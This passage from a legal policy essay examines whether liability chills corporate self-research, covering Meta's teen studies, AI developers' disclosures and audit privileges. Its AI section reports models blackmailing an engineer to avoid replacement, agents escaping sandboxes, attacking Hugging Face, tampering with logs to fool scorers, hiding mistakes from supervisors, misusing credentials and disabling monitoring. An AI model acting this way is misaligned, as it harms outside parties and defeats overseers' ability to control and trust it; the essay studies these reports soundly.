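Registration applies only to trials that companies choose to start, so it could reduce secrecy but also lead companies to run fewer studies, as in Polinsky and Shavell's model. The 2007 law countered this by letting the FDA order follow-up studies when it sees signs of a serious risk, and it also let the FDA require label changes. The FDA had neither power when it negotiated with Merck over Vioxx. But for new drugs that the FDA approved in 2009 and 2010, companies had finished only about half of the required follow-up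 studies after five or six years, and had not started a fifth of them.

Neither duty covers everything a company can learn from data it already has. If Merck ran its two memory trials today, it would have to post the number of deaths in each, but it would not have to register or publish the calculation that combined them.

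## What Meta and AI developers did as their research became evidence

Drug makers must run trials before they can sell a drug, but Meta had its researchers study how Instagram affects teenagers without being required to. Plaintiffs later showed the findings to juries. Testing Wagner's argument means looking at how a company changes its research after its findings become evidence, and Meta's record therefore comes close to such a test.

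In September 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing internal documents from Meta, then called Facebook, that former product manager Frances Haugen had copied. On one slide, researchers had written that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The company replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. It added that for 11 of the 12 problems surveyed, more of the girls who had the problem thought Instagram helped than thought it hurt. Families began suing Meta over young people's mental health soon afterward, and more than 40 state attorneys general sued in 2023.

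### Meta's rules for sensitive research

In October 2021, the *New York Times* reported that Meta had made some internal discussion groups about safety private. Meta then changed its rules for studying sensitive topics, such as children and harassment. The *Washington Post* described those rules in September 2025, using documents that current and former employees had given to Congress. Company lawyers suggested that researchers could reduce risk by involving a lawyer, so that attorney-client privilege might cover the work, or by describing their findings more vaguely and avoiding words like "illegal." AI developers now get similar advice about red teaming.

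Jason Sattizahn, one of the employees, had studied virtual reality. He said that a teenage boy in Germany told his team that adults had sexually propositioned the boy's younger brother in Meta's virtual worlds, and that a manager then ordered the recording deleted. Meta answered that privacy law can require companies to delete data about young children. It also said it had approved nearly 180 virtual reality studies on social issues since the start of 2022, some of them on young people's safety. That total suggests Meta was still willing to study risks, but it doesn't show how often lawyers narrowed or reworded studies, which is what Sattizahn and the others complained about.

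In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the District of Columbia's Superior Court ruled that Meta could not use attorney-client privilege to withhold certain messages in which its lawyers had advised researchers to block or remove findings, citing an exception for legal advice that furthers a crime or fraud. The federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers was more cautious in August 2026, according to the legal news service MLex (2026). She rejected an attempt to "impugn the entire process" and asked for specific examples. But in one instance she had reviewed, she found that a Meta lawyer had wrongly claimed privilege over an exchange with a researcher, and she suggested that the lawyer take an ethics course.

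Legal review may also have kept findings from people who could have acted on them. MLex reports that the states showed a federal jury a 2023 chat in which Instagram employees complained that company lawyers were redacting teen safety information before it reached Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. If they were right, Meta's fear of creating evidence left its own management less informed. In a piece published during a trial, Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, accuses Meta of systematically deleting research.

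### Leaks, bad press and lawsuits

How a company restricts its research suggests what it fears. Letting fewer employees read a report makes a leak less likely but does little in a lawsuit, because plaintiffs can obtain the report in discovery however few people have read it. Privilege can keep a report out of court but can't stop an employee from copying it. Vague wording helps against both leaks and lawsuits. Meta limited access and used privilege, so it probably feared both.

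Fear of bad press can be enough to stop a study. In 2020, Meta researchers found that people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. According to court filings that Reuters described in November 2025, Meta ended the project and told staff that the "existing media narrative" had tainted the results. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. At the time, Haugen had not yet leaked Meta's internal documents, and few people were suing the company over their mental health.

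A senior Meta data analyst gave a similar explanation to a Tennessee jury in August 2026. He said Meta shouldn't release its user research because the leak had shown him that others would misinterpret and misrepresent it, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. Meta's complaint about the body image slide makes this believable. But an employee testifying in a suit against his own company is unlikely to say it keeps research private to avoid such suits. He also argued for keeping research internal, not for stopping it, which fits the prediction that companies are more afraid to publish than to study.

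Another witness, former Meta data scientist George Volichenko, testified that the company's wellbeing team existed partly to shield it from lawsuits, according to the Daily Journal's *Ex-Meta scientist says wellbeing team partly aimed to shield company from lawsuits* (2026). His testimony suggests that lawsuits gave Meta a reason to do safety work, as the information-forcing argument predicts. However, he also said that Meta often sidelined safety features that threatened its main usage metrics. The team may have given Meta evidence of diligence without making its products much safer.

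The juries that ruled against Meta in March 2026 heard evidence from its internal research. A New Mexico jury ordered the company to pay $375 million in civil penalties for misleading the public about children's safety. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent toward a 20-year-old woman identified as K.G.M. and awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. Perez (2026), in *Zuckerberg grilled in court over social media harms on teens*, reports that Meta research presented at the Los Angeles trial indicated that parental supervision could not prevent compulsive use and that teenagers who had been through traumatic events were more inclined to overuse social media. Such findings weaken the defense that parents could have solved the problem, and they show that Meta could foresee which users were most at risk. The jurors also heard from K.G.M. and competing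 experts, so the research's effect on the award is unknown.

Candid messages about research can hurt a company as much as the research does. MLex reports that jurors in Tennessee saw messages in which a senior Meta researcher called the states' 2023 allegations "somewhat hard to refute" and compared the company's strategy to that of tobacco firms. OPB's *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off* (2026) describes how the states' federal trial, which opened in August, also relies heavily on internal studies that the states say contradict Meta's public statements. Deception claims like these depend on a gap between what a company knows and what it tells the public, which the company can close either by publishing more or by finding out less.

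Meta's lawyers evidently influenced how its researchers worked and wrote. It is unknown whether Meta now does less research on teenagers, because nobody outside the company has counted its studies by subject before and after 2021.

### What AI developers held back

AI developers have had less time to react. The Raine family's August 2025 suit was the first of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. Some developers had already begun to publish less. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, partly by delaying strategically valuable papers on generative AI for six months. These restrictions look like a response to competitors.

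In December 2025, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the economic damage AI might do, and that an economist had quit over it. Liability is a poor explanation for this too, since a worker who loses a job to a chatbot can't sue its developer in tort. OpenAI had commercial and political reasons to avoid headlines about unemployment. It seems to have held back findings that nobody could have sued over, as drug makers did when they withheld trials of ineffective antidepressants.

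Developers have also released models without the usual safety documents. In the spring of 2025, Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. Haste explains these gaps better than fear of lawsuits does, because both companies had published such documents before and Google did eventually publish its report.

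The gap in research on children is harder to explain away. Developers publish a great deal about how their models behave, but very little about how years of talking to chatbots affect a child's development. Wagner's argument would predict this, since any harm would be slow and hard to trace. But ChatGPT only appeared in late 2022, and studies of child development take years. Research on minors also requires parental consent, and a company that officially bars young children from its product may not want to document how many use it. Most of the harm would be of a kind courts rarely compensate, so tort liability is a weaker explanation than embarrassment or regulation.

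Plaintiffs have used developers' safety tools as evidence. The Raines allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide in their son's messages. In a suit over a fatal overdose, a family argues that ChatGPT's drug advice went against OpenAI's "own safety metrics," according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. Florida's attorney general alleges that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings, Fischer reports in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, and also wants to hold Altman personally liable. A developer without a monitoring system would have no flags like those the Raines cite, but it would also have less evidence that it took reasonable care.

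### What they published anyway

Developers have also published unflattering results when no law required it. In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model received information that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, it tried to blackmail the engineer 84 percent of the time. The result embarrassed Anthropic, but nobody could sue over it because the engineer was fictional. Even if liability deters research, it would give developers little reason to withhold a finding like this.

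OpenAI's research on its users is stronger evidence. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week experiment with about 1,000 people. Those who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. Nobody had yet sued OpenAI over a suicide. The Raines did in August 2025, and two months later the company published an estimate that 0.07 percent of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 percent had conversations that indicated possible suicidal planning. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in the second.

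These figures come close to the evidence that would most weaken the chilling argument, which is a developer publishing bad news about the same danger that families are suing it over. They show that OpenAI had notice of a large number of vulnerable users. However, OpenAI published them in an announcement about an improved model, which it said behaved as intended in 91 percent of difficult conversations about suicide, up from 77 percent. The figures measured how many users were in distress but not whether ChatGPT had made any of them worse, which is the question a lawsuit would depend on.

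OpenAI has also looked for dangers it didn't already know about. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method that uses people's reactions in real conversations to detect when a model has done something wrong. This is research on data that only the company holds, the kind of research Wagner would least expect. Because the method relies on users noticing and reacting to misbehavior, it would probably miss harms that develop slowly or that users enjoy.

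In July 2026, the company also reported that a model it had trained to work for long periods without giving up sometimes tried to get around the limits of its test environment. According to the company's account, quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, it paused access, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. Reports of problems that companies have already fixed are little evidence of how they handle dangers they can't fix.

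### The Hugging Face break-in

A much more serious incident happened that same month, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them with reduced safeguards inside isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. AI agents found a way to leave one another messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were trying to learn how to fool the automated scorer.

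Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI publicly admitted its involvement on July 21. How OpenAI learned of its role matters because a company gives up more by admitting something that nobody has traced to it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an alert from the company's own monitoring on July 19 led it to the connection, and that it then notified Hugging Face. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, however, OpenAI says it discovered its loss of control only after Hugging Face had informed it of the attack. If OpenAI's account is right, the company disclosed its role before Hugging Face had identified it, whereas under the complaint's version it had little left to hide.

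In early August, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the break-in, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). On August 24, MLex reported that Alabama had subpoenaed the company. Two days later, OpenAI published a long account and a technical report.

It made several admissions that would help a plaintiff in a negligence case:

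- **Notice.** In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't know about the board. The law generally treats what employees learn on the job as the company's knowledge, so this may not help OpenAI much.
- **Breach.** OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. Using a precaution it already owned would have been far cheaper than developing one.
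- **Causation.** OpenAI found that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this kind of test.

Plaintiffs usually struggle to prove what a missing precaution would have achieved. OpenAI ran experiments to measure what such precautions would achieve and published the results while states were investigating the company. Among the evidence on AI developers, this is the hardest to reconcile with a strong chilling effect.

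But OpenAI had less to lose by publishing than a company with a secret would have. The attack was already public, the states had told OpenAI to keep its records, and a court could have ordered it to hand them over. OpenAI could also use a frank report to reassure customers and show that it had responded carefully. Disclosure after outsiders have traced a harm to the company is consistent with both the chilling argument and the information-forcing argument.

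OpenAI kept some control over the independent investigation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six unpaid days at OpenAI. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and spoke in depth with nine researchers. OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information, but the investigators reported that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they noted. They could not run the main model themselves. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR considers such access necessary for a thorough investigation. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* at the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted the independence that US plane crash investigators have.

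The agreed scope left out whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective and whether similar incidents had happened before, which are the first questions a negligence lawyer would ask. OpenAI discussed both subjects in its own account on the same day, which makes it less likely that lawyers shaped the scope. The investigators specialize in how models behave and had originally planned to stay for only two days, which may also explain the omissions. OpenAI may have wanted to describe its failures in its own words, which would fit concern for its reputation as well as fear of lawsuits.

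### An incident that outsiders had not yet traced

OpenAI was less open about another incident, in which its agents also left messages on DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned wiki for German software developers. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts there and published a report on September 4. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks. OpenAI did not immediately explain the delay, according to CTech.

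The contrast with Hugging Face fits Dana's model, in which a company keeps quiet as long as outsiders are unlikely to make the connection. Yet the wiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, so damages would have been tiny. Embarrassment was probably the larger risk, especially from a second incident so soon after Hugging Face. OpenAI itself blamed the lack of a systematic way to report such findings.

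On September 17, OpenAI released a framework for reporting misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first six reports. In one, a model in training left notes 27 times telling its future self to ignore its normal constraints. In another, a model wrote notes about hiding mistakes from the people supervising it. A third model invented earnings figures after using exposed credentials without permission. The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI chooses what to report. None of the six incidents had an obvious victim with a large claim. In early October, OpenAI added that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

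### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 and cited the company's disclosures in his complaint. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), these included the October report about disabled monitoring and a research paper in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, and notes that the company had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

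The chilling argument predicts this penalty for publishing. But Bonta also attacks OpenAI for publishing too little. He accuses it of answering subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. The most damaging figure in the complaint came from what OpenAI told his office, not from a publication. OpenAI said it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) reports that the state counts only 28 of those as disclosed. If OpenAI had published nothing, the complaint would not have included the October report or the paper, but it probably still would have included the break-in and the count of incidents.

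OpenAI is already using its publications in its defense. Its spokesman described an "extensive and transparent effort" since the break-in and pointed to the technical and independent reports, according to the Associated Press. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that he also said California was singling out OpenAI over a problem "identified by every major AI lab." A rival that has disclosed less might conclude that OpenAI became a target because it disclosed more, or because its agents attacked another company for days.

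California accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance, not negligence, and wants penalties, an injunction and any profits from the conduct. What OpenAI knew may still matter, because in a 2017 lead paint case a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability for manufacturers that had promoted the paint while actually knowing of the hazard. The claim that OpenAI misled the public is also easier to prove if its internal findings contradict what it said.

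Nonprofits including Public Citizen had filed another suit four days earlier, against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. According to a November 2026 Claims Journal report, they want a court to block further development of the most advanced models, and they cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity. If judges accept such statements as proof of knowledge, executives may become more guarded in public. That would do less damage than losing test results, because other researchers learn little from general warnings about how a model fails. An executive's silence would also hardly make the danger unforeseeable, since many outside experts have given the same warnings.

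### What the law requires developers to disclose

The law now requires developers to publish some of what they publish, so that material is weak evidence of what they would publish by choice. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and the EU's AI Act has covered the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. Most leading developers, though not Meta, have also signed the safety part of an EU code of practice that explains how to comply with the act.

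| Rule | What large developers must publish | Deadline for reporting incidents to officials |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | Similar documents | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Summaries of safety documents, where needed to manage serious risks | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

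These rules leave large gaps. Under SB 53, most kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but this counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents in the Hugging Face attack tampered with records of their actions, but Wijk and colleagues found that the tampering was meant to fool an automated scorer, not people. OpenAI could therefore have argued that SB 53 did not require a report. The Next Web points out a similar gap in Europe's code, which covers security breaches and serious harm, since a wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category well.

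Incident reports also go to officials, not the public, and California exempts them from its public records law, so the reporting rules can't explain why OpenAI published its technical report or its October findings. The law has influenced other documents more directly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the terms "serious incidents" and "critical safety incidents," which come from the European and Californian rules. Since January 2026, a system card that only meets the Californian minimum has been evidence of compliance rather than openness. Better evidence of openness comes from voluntary reports published before then, detail beyond the minimum, and coverage of subjects that SB 53 leaves out, such as users' mental health.

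SB 53 comes closer to imposing a duty to investigate than the chemical reporting rule did. A large developer must publish how it assesses catastrophic risks, follow what it has published, and regularly send summaries of risks from using its models internally to the state, so it can't comply by refusing to investigate. But the developer partly writes its own obligations, and California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company broke its own internal policies. A lawyer reading that complaint might advise a developer to promise fewer tests or describe them less precisely.

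### Other reasons for silence

Trade secrecy explains some of what is missing. OpenAI removed from the investigators' report some context about how it had trained and used the main model, citing intellectual property. A company worried about competitors would likely delay papers on new abilities at least as long as papers on harm, while one worried about lawsuits would likely delay mainly the papers on harm. Developers could make these delays easy to check by publishing each study's completion date alongside its release date.

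Securities law requires a company that sells shares to the public to describe its material risks, and investors can sue it over a misleading prospectus even if it was careful. A developer that starts publishing more as it prepares to list its shares may therefore be responding to investors rather than to injured users. But risk descriptions in a prospectus are usually too general to help safety researchers, so a rise in detailed test results would need another explanation.

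Public records contain too little information to settle the question for AI. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists only 44 cases, across all developers, of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. OpenAI alone reported more than 80 losses of control to California. The definitions differ, but the public has evidently seen only a fraction of what developers know.

OpenAI's full list of incidents would be the most useful evidence of why it withheld some of them. If it had mostly withheld incidents in which agents damaged outsiders' systems, fear of lawsuits would be a likely reason. Withholding incidents that revealed how it trains models would suggest trade secrecy, and withholding harmless but embarrassing ones would suggest concern for its image. If the disclosed and undisclosed incidents looked alike, the most convincing explanation would be OpenAI's own, that it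 had no system for reporting them. Records of which incidents its lawyers reviewed and what they advised would also help, but OpenAI would probably claim privilege over the advice.

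## Earlier immunities and privileges for self-investigation

If fear of liability keeps companies from studying their products, protecting them from liability should produce more studies. Since the 1970s, American lawmakers and regulators have offered such protection to polluters, pilots, hospitals and lenders.

Legal protection for self-investigation comes in three forms. *Immunity* reduces or waives the penalty for what a company or person reports. A *privilege* keeps a document out of court, and usually out of plaintiffs' hands. *Confidentiality* keeps it from the public. A chemical maker that is immune from a regulator's fines can still lose a lawsuit to a cancer patient who reads the study it submitted. Wagner's penalty for knowledge comes from private lawsuits, so a privilege addresses it most directly. Confidentiality helps a company indirectly, by keeping outsiders from tracing the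 harm to it.

| Scheme | Whom it protects | Penalties | Use in court | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance Audit Program, 1991–1996 | Chemical companies with overdue risk reports | Reduced and capped | Allowed | Yes, except trade secrets |
| EPA Audit Policy, 1995 | Companies that report their own environmental violations | Partly waived | Allowed | Generally yes |
| State audit laws, from 1993 | Companies that check their own compliance | Waived in many states | Barred in many states | Often no |
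| Aviation Safety Reporting System, 1976 | Pilots and other aviation workers | Usually waived | Allowed, but reports are anonymous | Yes, without names |
| Self-test privilege, 1996 | Lenders that test themselves for discrimination | Unchanged | Barred | Only if the lender publishes |
| Patient Safety Act, 2005 | Hospitals and other health care providers | Unchanged | Barred, with few exceptions | Only without names |
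| Federal Rule 407 | Anyone who makes a repair after an injury | Unchanged | Barred as proof of fault | Unchanged |

### The Compliance Audit Program

By 1990, section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, which required companies to report substantial chemical risks, had given them a reason not to search their own files. If a company found an old study it should have reported, reporting it late would mean admitting to years of violations, with penalties of up to $25,000 a day. Some companies complained to EPA that these penalties discouraged them from searching.

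EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) offered companies a one-time deal. A company that registered had to search its files and pay $15,000 for each overdue study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other overdue study, with a cap of $1 million. A company paying $6,000 per study reached the cap with its 167th study and paid nothing for the rest. In return, EPA gave up its other civil claims under section 8(e) over those studies. It also warned that it would actively pursue violations by companies that did not register. EPA later extended the deadline to February 1992 and urged companies to send in studies as they found them.

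More than 100 companies took part, and the program brought in most of the roughly 11,000 overdue studies that the chemical industry turned over. For comparison, the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* puts the number of substantial-risk submissions since 1977 at over 20,000. The program produced the clearest response of any scheme here. But it rewarded companies for finding studies they already had, so it is evidence about disclosure and provides little evidence about whether immunity leads to new research.

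DuPont took part in the program but still withheld its 1981 data on pregnant workers. In a memorandum on its settlement with DuPont, EPA put the theoretical maximum penalty for that one omission at $183.8 million. DuPont argued that the data only confirmed animal results it had already reported, so it may have thought it didn't have to report them. But the program could not have protected DuPont from its neighbors' lawsuits or from restrictions on PFOA, and both threatened it far more than a $15,000 fine.

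The program also weakened EPA's later case against DuPont. EPA had issued so many notices, waivers and amendments over five years that the judge had "great difficulty making sense" of what it had promised DuPont. The agency agreed to limit its penalty claim for the unreported water contamination to the years before DuPont's 1996 settlement under the program, which reduced the claim to about $1 million.

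Giving a study to EPA also did not always inform the public, because companies could ask EPA to keep parts of a submission confidential. EDF's *Decades of Out-of-Control CBI* (2025) reports that companies claimed confidentiality for more than a quarter of all substantial-risk notices, and that 80 percent of those claims covered the chemical's identity. Companies therefore asked EPA to withhold the chemical's identity in at least one in five notices.

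### EPA's Audit Policy

In 1995, EPA adopted a standing policy for environmental violations in general. EPA still collects the part of a fine that recovers what the company gained by breaking the law. It waives all of the "gravity" part, which punishes the violation, if the company found the violation through a systematic audit, reported it within 21 days, corrected it within 60 and took steps to prevent a repeat. A company that has no systematic audit program but meets the other conditions gets a 75 percent reduction in the gravity part. Repeated violations and those that may cause serious harm don't qualify.

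By October 1999, about 670 organizations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico 2004) examined 137 disclosure cases containing about 3,400 violations. Of these violations, 91.5 percent involved reporting or record-keeping, compared with 17.0 percent in EPA's ordinary enforcement. The average proposed fine, before any reduction, was $5,674 per violation, compared with $17,800 in the agency's own administrative cases. The telephone company GTE accounted for 600 violations, most of them failures to tell authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid.

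The design of the policy may explain this. Let *F* be the full fine, *g* the share of it that EPA waives, and *q* the chance that EPA would discover the violation by itself. Reporting costs the company (1 − *g*)*F*, and silence has an expected cost of *qF*. The company gains by reporting if

*g* > 1 − *q*.

The gravity part made up 98 percent of GTE's fine, so GTE gained by reporting if EPA had more than a 2 percent chance of finding out. A company that has put off replacing expensive pollution equipment has saved much more money, and EPA would still collect those savings even if it reported. If the gravity part is only half of its fine, the company gains by reporting only if EPA would probably have caught it anyway.

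Private lawsuits could also explain the pattern. Pfaff and Sanchirico point out that a corrected paperwork violation generally can't support a private suit, while an admission of illegal emissions may help people the emissions harmed. If so, companies would accept EPA's offer only for violations that had no victims. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right. They also considered whether some companies confessed to trivial violations to distract regulators from serious ones.

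An earlier paper, *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000), proposed linking fines to how hard a company had investigated. Under the proposal, EPA would reduce the fine if the company's investigation had helped EPA detect the violation, even if the company had never volunteered it. Investigating would then not raise the company's expected fine, so it could look for the serious problems too.

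It is hard to say how many of these disclosures the policy caused. According to *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing*, EPA's only formal evaluation was a voluntary survey of a small number of companies that had used the policy. In the comments EPA collected, several companies wrote that they would have disclosed anyway, because of company policy or to comply with the law. One wrote that it would not have disclosed without protection from fines.

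### Inspections and self-reporting

*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel 2008) compared facilities that used the Audit Policy with others that could have. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, or if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Immunity therefore seems to encourage disclosure, but partly because companies expect regulators to catch them otherwise.

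*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment*, by contrast, found no evidence that inspections or enforcement increased use of the policy. It compared 551 companies that had used the policy with 551 that had not, but regulators had recently caught every company in the second group breaking the law. With so much enforcement in the comparison group, the study would have had trouble detecting an effect.

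Evidence from federal agencies supports Short and Toffel. GAO (1995) found that civilian agencies, which must also obey environmental law, might have little incentive to audit themselves because regulators had inspected few of their sites. Inspections may also affect what companies do after they disclose. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* describes research by Short showing that companies that promise to police themselves comply better afterward only under certain conditions. In Short and Toffel's work, one of those conditions was close monitoring by regulators.

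An inspector can find a leaking pipe but not a slow harm that shows up only in a company's own data. The chance of detecting such a harm, *q*, is close to zero, so even a generous immunity gives the company little reason to disclose it.

### State audit privileges

Oregon passed the first environmental audit privilege in 1993, and 27 states eventually had laws granting a privilege, immunity or both, according to *Cooperation With Government Agencies Under Environmental Audit Privilege/Immunity Laws, Rules, and Policies*. The privilege typically keeps a company's audit report out of court if the company corrects the problems it finds.

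Some states passed such laws and others didn't, so researchers could compare them. The National Conference of State Legislatures telephoned 988 manufacturing facilities and found that the laws had no effect on how much companies audited or disclosed (Stoner and Miller 1999). Stoner and Miller worked for EPA, which opposed the laws, but the legislatures' organization ran the survey.

This result counts against the claim that fear of disclosure discourages self-investigation, but the laws offered incomplete protection. FindLaw notes that they did not restrict federal enforcement, so a company's audit could still be used against it, and a company with plants in several states faced differing rules. The audits also checked compliance with regulations. A company that has to comply anyway has good reason to run them, but far less reason to research a hazard that no regulation covers.

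The privileges could make regulators' work harder. According to EPA, Mississippi's audit law impaired the state's ability to enforce its lead-paint program until the legislature changed it. Dana argued in 1996 that audit privileges would weaken companies' incentive to prevent violations, though Dana's later model supports some liability relief for companies that test. Hester (2022) finds that there are still no comprehensive data on whether such privileges promote good behavior or obstruct enforcement.

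### Reports from pilots

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Its crew had misunderstood a controller's clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the pilots at TWA.

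The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in 1975 by promising limited immunity to pilots who reported such incidents. Few did, because the FAA could also suspend their licenses. In 1976 it handed the program to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA's staff read each report, contact the writer if they need more information, and then remove names and other identifying details before adding reports to a public database.

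A pilot who breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days usually avoids a fine or suspension, though the FAA may still record the violation. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew now submit around 100,000 reports in a typical year, and NASA has received more than two million in total.

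The increase after 1976 suggests that people care about who receives a report as well as what immunity they get for making it. Nobody can say how many crashes the system has prevented, because engines, cockpit instruments and training also improved over the period in which flying became much safer. The reports can't be used to measure how often a problem occurs, since people choose whether to file them.

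This success is also weak evidence about tort liability. A near miss usually injures nobody, so nobody has grounds to sue, and the program excludes accidents. The immunity protects a worker's license rather than an employer's money. Pilots also encounter problems during ordinary flights, whereas a company has to pay to look for them.

### Hospitals' reviews of their own mistakes

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 is much more relevant to injury lawsuits, because patients may sue hospitals over the same mistakes that an internal review examines. In 1999, the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans in hospitals each year. It recommended legal protection for research into those errors.

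The act created a federal privilege for what it calls patient safety work product. This includes analysis that a hospital prepares for a patient safety organization, a government-listed outside body that studies reports from many providers. The analysis is privileged and confidential, with narrow exceptions such as some criminal cases. The privilege does not cover medical records or information that the hospital keeps for other purposes, so an injured patient can still prove what happened but usually can't see what the hospital concluded about it.

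In 2019, the health department's inspector general reported that 59 percent of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organization. Nearly all of those hospitals found it valuable, and 80 percent believed that its feedback had helped prevent harm. The inspector general's reviews of medical records give a better measure than these opinions. They found that 27 percent of hospitalized Medicare patients suffered harm during a month in 2008 and 25 percent during a month in 2018. The two reviews used somewhat different methods, and many other things changed in those ten years. Any improvement in safety due to the privilege was too small to detect in these figures.

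One reason may be that the main obstacle was staff not recognizing which events to report, rather than fear of lawsuits, and a privilege addresses only the fear. The inspector general found that hospital staff had reported only 14 percent of the harm patients suffered in the 2008 sample. Staff had not thought of most of the other events as something to report.

Courts have also made the protection less certain. In 2004, Florida voters gave patients a constitutional right to see records of adverse medical incidents, and in 2017 the state's supreme court held that the federal act did not override that right for records that state law required. A hospital has less reason to write a candid analysis if it can't predict whether a judge will protect the document.

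### Lenders that test themselves

In 1996, Congress gave lenders a privilege that prevents regulators and rejected applicants from obtaining the results of certain tests lenders run to check whether they discriminate. For example, a bank might send Black and white testers with similar finances to ask about a mortgage, then compare how its staff treated them. If the bank finds a likely violation, it keeps the privilege only if it takes appropriate corrective action, which can include compensating the people affected. It also loses the privilege if it publishes the results or uses them in its own defense.

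The privilege covers only tests that create new information. A bank gets no protection for the results of a statistical analysis of its existing loan files, although such an analysis would often be its most informative study. Under a similar rule, Alder could protect the results of test conversations with simulated users, but not the comparison of real transcripts that revealed the danger to Paul.

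No agency publishes a count of protected self-tests, so it is unknown whether the privilege led to more of them. Lenders have good reasons to hesitate to run them, because handing the results to a regulator would waive the privilege and a judge might later find the corrective action inadequate. A bank could therefore fix a problem and still have to produce the test.

In the earlier figures for Alder, a study was ruinous only if the company ignored it. An unconditional privilege would most help a company that ignores its findings, by sparing it punitive damages. Linking the privilege to a remedy solves this problem, which state audit laws handled less consistently.

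### Later repairs and self-critical analysis

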